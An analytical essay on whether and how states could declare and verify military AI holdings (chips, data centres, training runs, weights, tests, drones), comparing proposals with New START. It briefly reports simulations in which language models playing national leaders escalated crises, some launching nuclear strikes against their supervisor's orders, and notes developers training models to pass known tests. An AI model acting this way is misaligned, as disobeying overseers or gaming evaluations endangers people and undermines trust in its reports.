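Every missile in the New START database was a single object that could last for decades, and an inspector who had read its serial number could recognise it at another base. Military AI is a much looser category that could include the chips in an army's computers, the software that runs on those computers, the buildings that house them, or the drones that use the software in battle. Some of these are about as easy to count as missiles, but a count of others would mean very little.

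| What a state could declare | Unit | How long the entry stays accurate | Can it be copied? | What outsiders can already see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | One chip, or its equivalent in a standard chip | Years | No | Production and most sales |
| Data centres | One site, or its power in megawatts | Years for the site, months for its capacity | No | Large sites |
| Training runs | Total arithmetic operations | The run ends within weeks or months | A state can repeat it | Very little |
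| Model weights | One file | Until the next update | Yes, at almost no cost | Nothing, unless the owner releases them |
| Test results | One score, for one model on one test | Until the model or the test changes | Yes | Only published scores |
| Fielded systems | One drone, vehicle or missile | Years for the hardware, much less for the software | Only the software | The hardware |

### Chips

Chips are the closest equivalent to missiles, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that make cutting-edge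 AI chips at fewer than 20.

Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Inspectors could similarly count the chips leaving a chip plant. But the most important chip plants belong to a Taiwanese company, so the United States and China could not arrange such inspections just by opening their own factories to each other.

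The two sides would also have to agree on a unit, because some chips are much more powerful than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by the H100's rate. A TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A database would need both the number of chips, which inspectors can count, and their H100-equivalents, which governments would want for comparing computing power.

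Outsiders already know a good deal about who owns AI chips. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

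However, ownership data reveal little about who uses AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Estimates of use are also much rougher than estimates of ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind was using about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

A defence ministry that rented its computing power from a commercial company could also truthfully declare that it owned no AI chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. A useful declaration would therefore probably have to cover all of a country's large chip holdings, including civilian ones. START did not have to cover private holdings, because no private company owned ballistic missiles.

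### Data centres

The largest data centres are easy to detect. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts used by the city of San Diego. Epoch finds such sites with satellite images, building permits and other public sources, and can study some foreign ones too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger in China.

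These methods find only part of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites, which held about 15 percent of the total in late 2025. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* reports that its data covered about 26 percent by the end of March 2026. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so most of the remaining computing power is probably at smaller sites.

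Governments have better satellites, but they would face the same difficulty with small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres look much like other commercial buildings. The estimate rests on a single public study, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state is hiding its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a rival could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

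A photograph of a data centre gives only a rough idea of how many chips it holds. The site typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so an analyst estimating the number of chips from power draw has to estimate this overhead and guess the type of chip. A photograph also cannot show whether an army or a bank is using the chips.

Capacity can also change quickly at a site that looks much the same from above. Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. A database updated every six months, as New START's was, could have listed only half the site's actual capacity before the next update.

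### Would a gap in the figures prove anything?

Inspectors could check a random sample of declared chips, with the same odds of finding a false entry as in a sample of missiles. To look for undeclared chips, a rival could instead compare the declaration with the number the state should have:

expected stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − scrapped chips

Suppose a rival estimates that a state has acquired 5 million chips, give or take 3 percent, and has scrapped or exported none. The state declares 4.9 million. (These numbers are invented.)

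- The true number acquired is between 4.85 million and 5.15 million.
- The declaration falls 100,000 short of the central estimate.
- The margin of error is 150,000.

The gap is within the margin of error, so the state may have declared every chip it has or left out as many as 250,000.

Better records could make the same gap more revealing. Suppose the 5 million chips arrived in five equal yearly batches, and the estimate for each year had an error of 3 percent, or 30,000 chips. If the yearly errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, and the combined error would be about √5 × 30,000, or 67,000 chips. A gap of 100,000 would then need an explanation. But if the rival overlooked the same supplier every year, the errors would add up.

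The state might also reply that the missing chips had worn out. A failure rate of 2 percent would account for all 100,000. The state would need to provide evidence that the chips were destroyed, as the START parties did by leaving the remains of missiles in the open for satellites to photograph. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using identifiers that are hard to fake.

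The loss of 100,000 chips from a count would matter less as the largest data centres grow. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then. If the trend has held, the largest now has the equivalent of close to 1.5 million H100s, and 100,000 missing H100s would be about 7 percent of that. If the missing chips were TPUv7s, which are more powerful, the share would be about 16 percent.

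A state with 7 percent of the leading cluster's computing power could not train a model to match the world's best unless its methods were much more efficient. But it could run finished models for its armed forces, and it would have as much computing power as anyone had at a single site a little over two years ago. For missiles, a 3 percent error would be very large, because 3 percent of New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers is 21.

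### Training runs, models and test results

Once a training run is over, the chips are used for other work and only the records and the finished model remain. Outsiders may notice that a data centre is busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that its power use would reliably show what a determined state was doing there. A state can also divide a run among several sites. In one of their examples, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each do the work of a single cluster of 100,000. They think a state trying to break an agreement would readily pay the extra cost, which they illustrate with a figure of 30 percent.

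*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the records that could support a declaration. A complete "training transcript" would include the data, the settings and the successive versions of the model. A checker could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training run to see whether they gave approximately the declared result. A match would be good evidence that the run took place as described.

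Checking a declared run would not show that the state had declared all its runs. To establish that, a checker has to account for the time of every chip. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared work used 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 would be enough to keep about 417 chips busy all month. That time might have been lost to idleness or repairs, or used for undeclared work. A rival can tolerate this uncertainty more easily at one site than across a thousand.

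A state can copy model weights, the numbers that training produces, as often as it likes, so the number of copies it declares has no military meaning. But it could declare which models it has. Harack and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters computed from a file. The state hands over the string and keeps the file. If it later shows the file to a checker, the checker can use the string to confirm that it is the file the state committed to. Even slight retraining produces a different file, so every update would need a new entry. An undeclared model may leave nothing for a satellite or an inspector to find.

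A rival would learn more about what a model can do from test results. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: ensuring that the checker has the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and measuring something that matters. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried protecting secrets with confidential computing, a feature of some chips that lets two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data. The trial did not involve hostile governments, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions of the technology.

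Even a secure test would show only how the model performed on that test on that day. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep some tests secret. Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing is too immature to establish many of the properties governments would care about.

### Drones and other fielded weapons

Inspectors under the CFE Treaty counted tanks and helicopters, and they could count drones in much the same way. Deciding which drones count as AI would be harder. Two drones that look identical may carry different software, and the owner can change it after the inspectors leave. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. They rate the chances of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort.

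Some possible methods of checking are fairly simple. A state could show that the AI in a weapon has no connection to the firing mechanism, or that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. Both demonstrations would reveal design details that might help a rival develop countermeasures. The weapon could also keep a log of its actions for a neutral body to examine later, perhaps years after a war, but the findings would come much too late for a rival that wanted to know what it was facing.

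A more ambitious method would compare a commitment for the software in the weapon with one for an approved model. Harack and colleagues know of no hardware that can do this securely, and they think it might take several years to develop. For now, a declaration of fielded systems would give the number of machines and the owner's unverified account of what they can do.

### Proposals for checking AI declarations

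The four main studies published since late 2024 disagree more about what to assume than about the methods.

| Study | Main assumptions | Stated confidence | Time to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Governments badly want an agreement, and some may spend billions to evade it | Verifying many agreements is probably feasible, but most methods are not ready | Under a year for a chip registry; at least two years for chips that securely report their location |
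| Baker and colleagues | Checks cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months | States could eventually verify compliance, but the technical methods can probably be evaded until research advances | Soonest for methods that rely on people |
| Harack and colleagues | Training can be spread over many small sites, methods improve fast, and armed forces use AI in secret | Cautious optimism about data centres, much less about weapons | Perhaps several months for some devices; a few years for a full system |
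| Koopmanschap and Barten | Every AI chip is in a monitored facility; legal and sovereignty problems are set aside | Good for known chips and new ones; poor for small hidden sites | No timetable; they consider chip tracking feasible with today's supply chain |

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions. Did the state do the computing work it declared? Does that work comply with the rules? Did its known data centres do anything else? Does it have other data centres? They propose six layers of evidence, each of which, if fully developed, could answer all four:

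1. security features inside AI chips
2. devices that record the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, combined with repeats of the declared work
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

A state that wants to cheat will do so where its rival is least able to check, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Several layers of checks make cheating harder, because a state that can deceive a sensor may still need help from engineers who could report the deception.

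The layers that depend on people could start soonest. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Google, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. But a state can restrict secret work to a few carefully chosen people, and automation may reduce the number it needs. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed people at dozens of sites for years before a senior scientist defected.

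The first layer could give the most precise evidence, but existing chips may be too insecure for it. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Governments could attach the recording devices and sensors to existing chips, although they might need millions of these attachments.

The Oxford scheme relies on a data centre that neither side controls alone. It would work roughly as follows:

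1. Both governments inspect the equipment in the declaring state's data centre and then monitor it continuously.
2. As the data centre works, it produces commitments for its data, code and models.
3. The state later sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and inspected.
4. Computers there confirm that the originals match the commitments, then run the rival's secret tests on them.
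5. Both governments receive the results, and the neutral data centre deletes the originals.

If the scheme worked, a rival could check a model without possessing it. But no existing system does all this, and the scheme alone cannot check AI that uses outside tools such as the internet. This is a serious gap because many current AI systems use such tools.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the policies in eight proposals and found that they focused mostly on monitoring known chips. Fewer policies dealt with finding hidden chips, the task they expect to become impossible first as the relevant facilities get smaller. New START's inspections were also weaker at finding hidden weapons than at checking known ones.

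Koopmanschap and Barten also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, a problem that would be central between rivals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of the bilateral arrangements in their database, which covers 33 treaties. For a treaty with many members, they favour a new international inspectorate that would use continuous remote monitoring and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

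### What about classified facilities?

Any declaration of military AI would soon have to cover data centres that a government does not want foreigners to enter. Scher and Thiergart regard this as a reason to track chips instead of buildings. If states had to declare every medium-sized or large data centre, the list would include those that run classified networks, and governments might refuse inspections there. Most data centres on the list would also contain no AI chips. But tracking chips only postpones the problem, because once a chip enters a classified building, a rival that cannot follow it still has to decide whether to believe the owner about its location and use.

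Baker and colleagues intend the same confidentiality technology to protect company secrets and state secrets, so in principle it could work at a military site. But it would have to withstand attacks by the world's best intelligence services. Koopmanschap and Barten require every AI chip to be in a monitored facility, which would include military chips, and say that they have not assessed the political obstacles.

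Harack and colleagues make the most specific proposal, which they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container and seal it. Its owner could then move it to a secret location, and a data link would show that the seal was intact and that the chips were operating within the agreed rules. Under New START, the locations of mobile missiles on patrol could similarly stay secret.

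The container would be harder to manage than a missile. Its data link might give away its position, and the owner would have to bring it back for inspection whenever a broken chip needed replacing. Armed forces might also refuse to share such detailed data. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could train models at known sites and use the containers only to run the finished models. A rival would then have less to check, but the system an army relied on in wartime would depend almost entirely on an untested seal.

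### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

No government could declare every computer it owns, so an agreement needs a minimum size for what must be declared. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a set number of operations. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ and the two loosest at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount required falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. By then, the loosest limit would have to be as strict as the strictest is now to cover the same capability.

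Chips also use less electricity each year for the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an efficiency improvement of about 1.6 times a year. The table applies both rates to a training run that would have occupied all of Colossus 1 in September 2024, assuming the run always takes the same number of weeks.

| September | H100-equivalents needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW |
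| 2025 | 33,000 | 21 MW |
| 2026 | 11,000 | 4 MW |
| 2027 | 3,700 | 1 MW |

On these figures, a run that needed the world's largest AI data centre in 2024 would already fit in a building too small for satellites to identify reliably. The threefold estimate dates from 2024 and is probably too low for 2026. If so, the threshold becomes outdated faster than the table shows.

A fixed threshold would also cover more sites over time. In September 2024, only the largest data centre in Epoch's record reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, but a site of that size is now small by the standards of the leading companies. Meanwhile, it would become possible to match the most capable models of 2024 with equipment that nobody had to declare.

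One response is to keep lowering the threshold, but the number of sites covered then rises steeply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Baker and colleagues would instead let the threshold rise and fall with the leading systems. They accept that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, and want governments to use the time before it spreads to prepare defences.

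Either way, the parties would have to revise their agreement often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Russia has blocked the Vienna Document's five-yearly update since 2016. An AI agreement that needed everyone's consent for each revision could become obsolete much faster than the Vienna Document.

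A threshold that keeps up with the leading systems would still miss much of the AI in weapons. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small models are often enough for narrow military uses. An army could put AI in thousands of drones without carrying out a training run large enough to declare.

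## Would states have reason to declare military AI to rivals?

Even if inspectors could count every AI chip in a country, its government would need a reason to give the figure to a rival. Under START, each side got a limit on the other's missiles in return for its data. The United States, China and Russia have not agreed to limit the military AI they hold, and the promises that Washington and Beijing exchanged in 2026 commit them to very little disclosure.

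### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Both governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump seems less worried about AI than Xi. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

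The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a promise about military AI. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first wording would cover a drone that chooses on its own which truck to hit, but the second might not. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

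Russia is outside these talks. In November 2025, Russia and the United States both voted against a UN General Assembly committee's resolution on autonomous weapons. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues compare the major powers' resistance to binding rules on such weapons with the defeat of biological weapons inspections in 2001. They warn that military AI could end up the same way, with states reporting voluntarily and nobody checking the reports.

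None of these steps gives a rival any figures on the chips, models or weapons that another state's armed forces use.

### Which bargain would need the data?

A database would do almost nothing to help verify the promise of human involvement, because a count of chips cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. The army's own strike logs might, but no army is likely to give them to a rival.

Human involvement is also a weak safeguard if people defer to the machine. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that pointed to the Maven Smart System, an AI intelligence platform the Pentagon uses. The system had processed old data that still classified the school as part of a military compound. People took part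 in the decision to strike, so it might well have satisfied the rule Bessent described.

Fear of accidental escalation is a better basis for cooperation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the results are weak evidence of how today's would behave. But every government has an interest in not mistaking a rival's malfunction for an attack. Rivals could serve that interest by notifying each other of incidents, without sharing any data on their holdings. Russia and the United States still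 announce missile launches in this way, although their database has lapsed.

A limit on AI development would need data on chip holdings, because each side would want to know whether the other had enough chips to break it. But governments may not want such a limit. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, but nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. States also tend to keep the option of using a new technology when they are unsure what it can do.

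Lamberth and Scharre also point out that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it. The Minab strike suggests that armed forces are already coming to depend on AI for intelligence and targeting.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

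The data exchange resembles START's, with shorter intervals:

- Within 120 days, each state registers every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register gives location, type, quantity, connections and any serial numbers.
- The state updates the register at least every 90 days.
- It gives 14 days' notice before moving chips and waits for approval.
- It keeps counting broken chips until an international body certifies their destruction.

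The threshold is low because 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week, though they would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The register would therefore cover much ordinary military equipment. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the threshold, and a headquarters or a warship could easily have that many. A navy would not want to register its warship's location, but New START dealt with a similar problem by listing submarines at their home bases.

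Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. Their proposal would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, but somebody would still have to verify that the chips were not doing prohibited work. They concede that other parties might consider this special treatment unfair.

A country that suspected another of hiding chips could request a challenge inspection, and each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. But every inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own military sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that spying inside military facilities may not be feasible.

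The draft would also make military computing power easier to attack. It would gather chips in declared buildings, partly so that other states could disable them if the owner broke the agreement. Inspectors might use devices that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this vulnerability an advantage because it discourages cheating, but a defence ministry would see it as giving a rival the means to shut down its computers in a crisis.

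A government that believed superintelligence could kill everyone might accept the risk of declaring its military AI to rivals. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### What a rival would learn

The military disadvantage of a declaration depends on what the state discloses. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, since no state has yet made such a declaration to a rival.

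| Disclosure | What a rival could gain | Likely military cost |
|---|---|---|
| National chip total | The scale of the country's computing power | Low for the United States, higher for China |
| List of the largest data centres | Confirmation of possible targets | Low, because most are already visible |
| Which sites the armed forces use | A way to choose among those targets | High |
| Test results for a military model | Weaknesses to exploit | Moderate to high |
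| Model weights | A working copy | Very high |
| Notice of an accident | Evidence that a system is unreliable | Usually low |

Declaring AI would probably be more dangerous than declaring missiles. A rival that obtains a model's weights has the model itself, whereas learning a silo's coordinates does not give it the missile inside. Data centres are also easier targets than the forces START covered. Silos have thick concrete walls and submarines can hide at sea, but a large data centre cannot move and depends on power lines and cooling equipment that an attacker could damage.

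Some strategists already expect such attacks. Fujimoto and Benz describe a theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. If governments adopted this approach, a rival's list of data centres would help their planners choose targets.

The counterargument is that a rival already has most of that list. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know where the large data centres are. A rival would learn almost nothing about an army's plans from a national total that mixes civilian and military chips. The total also goes out of date quickly, so a rival could not rely on it for long.

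For totals and large sites, this opposing argument is the stronger of the two, provided that the declaring state does not identify which sites its armed forces use. Identifying those sites would reveal more than listing their coordinates. It might also make companies reluctant to accept military customers, since an enemy would have more reason to attack their buildings.

Declaring even the total number of its chips would hurt China more than the United States, because it would help Washington judge how well its export controls are holding China back. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own, and a Chinese declaration would help American officials find out whether he is right. If it listed chips by type, they could see which ones had reached China despite the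 controls. Serial numbers might even help them trace the sellers.

### Could states exchange test results instead?

In the Lawfare article *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments share the results of evaluations, which score a model on set tasks, and of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The exchange would leave out holdings and would begin among states that had signed an American declaration on responsible military use of AI. China had responded to the declaration with its own initiative, so the first participants would mostly have been American partners.

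States could also hold joint exercises, much like diplomatic war games, and watch how a model responded. If they came to trust each other, they could exchange the testers' prompts and answer questions about the data behind the model.

Shoker and colleagues argue that test results show what a model can do without revealing much about how its developer built it. They point out that several AI companies let visitors to a hacking conference test their models in 2023. The argument is persuasive about copying, since a rival cannot rebuild a model from its scores, but much less persuasive about countermeasures. The conference models were general-purpose language models, while an army might have to share results for a system that finds tanks. If the results showed that the system often missed snow-covered vehicles, a rival would know when to move its tanks.

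Their most interesting argument has the same problem. They suggest that if a state has already disclosed a fault, rivals may be more willing to believe that a later incident was an accident. That could prevent a war, but the state would first have to tell its rivals how its weapon fails. Governments would probably agree to disclose faults in a system that sorts reports long before they agreed to do so for one that selects targets.

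### Private owners and civilian chips

A government that wanted to declare its country's chips would have to collect the figures from private companies, some of which would not want competitors to see them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that this obstacle is manageable. After ratifying it, the United States passed a law in 1998 that made private companies comply. Scher and colleagues would likewise leave large data centres privately owned but require the owners to accept monitoring. A simple national total would be easier on companies because it would not reveal what any one of them owned.

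Rented chips are harder to deal with. Suppose a Chinese company rents 50,000 chips in a data centre in a third country. Under the draft agreement, the state hosting the data centre would declare them, so they would not appear in China's figures even if the company used them to work for the Chinese army. If the user's country had to declare them instead, it would need records from a foreign company, and the same chips might serve customers from ten countries in a day.

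The military and civilian uses of a model are just as hard to separate. Shoker and colleagues note that developers can adapt one general model to very different tasks, so rivals cannot infer what a state intends to do with a model from the fact that it has one. START's negotiators rarely faced this problem, because intercontinental missiles in silos have no civilian use.

Another approach is to ask the companies to disclose. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, which he wants to conclude as the "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), developers would be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they managed those risks. The agreement would also aim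 to ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the proposal would at least reach the right governments. But the announcement does not mention military AI. A company might have to report that its model misbehaved in a laboratory, while an army using the same model could leave a similar failure in the field unreported.

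### More than two powers

START needed only two governments to agree. Lamberth and Scharre think this is one reason the Americans and Soviets could manage such complicated rules. AI is spreading much more widely, and an exchange between Washington and Beijing would leave out Russia and many other countries with armed drones.

If each pair of countries had its own confidential exchange, n countries would need n(n − 1)/2 exchanges, or ten for five countries. The Vienna Document avoids this by having members send every declaration to all the others, but each government can then disclose only what it would be willing to show the member it trusts least. Under the superintelligence draft, the international body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. If Russia or France joined, it would therefore be declaring its chips to both countries, and at first it would have no seat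 on the Executive Council.

Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states should go ahead without the great powers. In 2007 a group of governments frustrated by vetoes began separate talks on cluster munitions, and 111 states signed the resulting convention, though the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make their use less acceptable, but it could not create a data exchange between rivals that had not joined.

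Their analysis of 128 arms control agreements between 1817 and 2021 is also discouraging about the timing. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires rivals to have some trust in each other while both feel very vulnerable. American-Chinese relations in late 2026 offer a little of this. The two presidents planned four meetings that year, but Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. American-Russian relations offer less, and Russia has refused to separate arms control from its other disputes.

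### A minimal exchange

If the United States and China wanted to start with the least sensitive information, they could adapt New START roughly as follows. The thresholds and deadlines are illustrative.

| | New START | AI exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | Deployed missiles and bombers, warheads, and launchers | AI chips in the country, in H100-equivalents, to the nearest 100,000 |
| Sites | Bases and other declared facilities | Data centres above 100 megawatts, with coordinates and power capacity |
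| Full update | Every six months | Every three months |
| Notifications | Usually within five days of a change | Within 30 days of a site passing 100 megawatts |
| Warnings | Missile launches, under a separate agreement | AI failures that the other side could mistake for an attack |
| Withheld | Positions of mobile missiles on patrol | Military users, models, test results, serial numbers and smaller sites |
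| Published about the other side | Only the three totals | Only the national total |
| Checks | Inspections and satellites | Satellites and sales records |

The site threshold is ten times the size that satellites can reliably detect, so each side could check most of the other's list without sending inspectors. Including civilian data centres would mean the armed forces didn't have to identify their own. Leaving out serial numbers would protect China's suppliers, although Beijing might still object to giving a total. Each government could publish whatever it liked about itself.

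The incident warnings would go through the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. The sender might report that a naval drone had lost contact with its operators, and give the area and time, but would not have to explain the software or the fault.

### What the exchange would miss

Critics could fairly object that this exchange is safe only because it leaves out almost everything of military interest. If a country declared 5 million H100-equivalents and its armed forces used 100,000 of them, it could triple the military share to 300,000 without changing its declaration. If demand for civilian chatbots then added a million chips, the declared total would rise by a fifth and might alarm a rival for no reason. New START totals did not have this problem, because every deployed missile they counted was a weapon.

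Without a limit, neither side would lose much by stopping. They might then neglect the exchange, as many governments neglect the UN Register.

Supporters of the exchange could answer that India and Pakistan still swap lists of nuclear sites that are probably incomplete. But those lists exist to support a promise not to attack the sites. Washington and Beijing could try to make the same promise about each other's listed data centres. In a war, however, each would want to disable the computers that directed the other's drones, and some of those computers would be in the same buildings as civilian ones. A promise not to sabotage the data centres in peacetime would be easier to make, but hard to enforce, because the victim of a cyberattack often cannot prove who did it.

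The objection is much weaker against the incident warnings. A commander who has just lost sight of a rival's drone needs to know what happened to it, and the number of chips in the rival's country would not help. The warnings would therefore be useful even if the database were incomplete or the two governments never created one.
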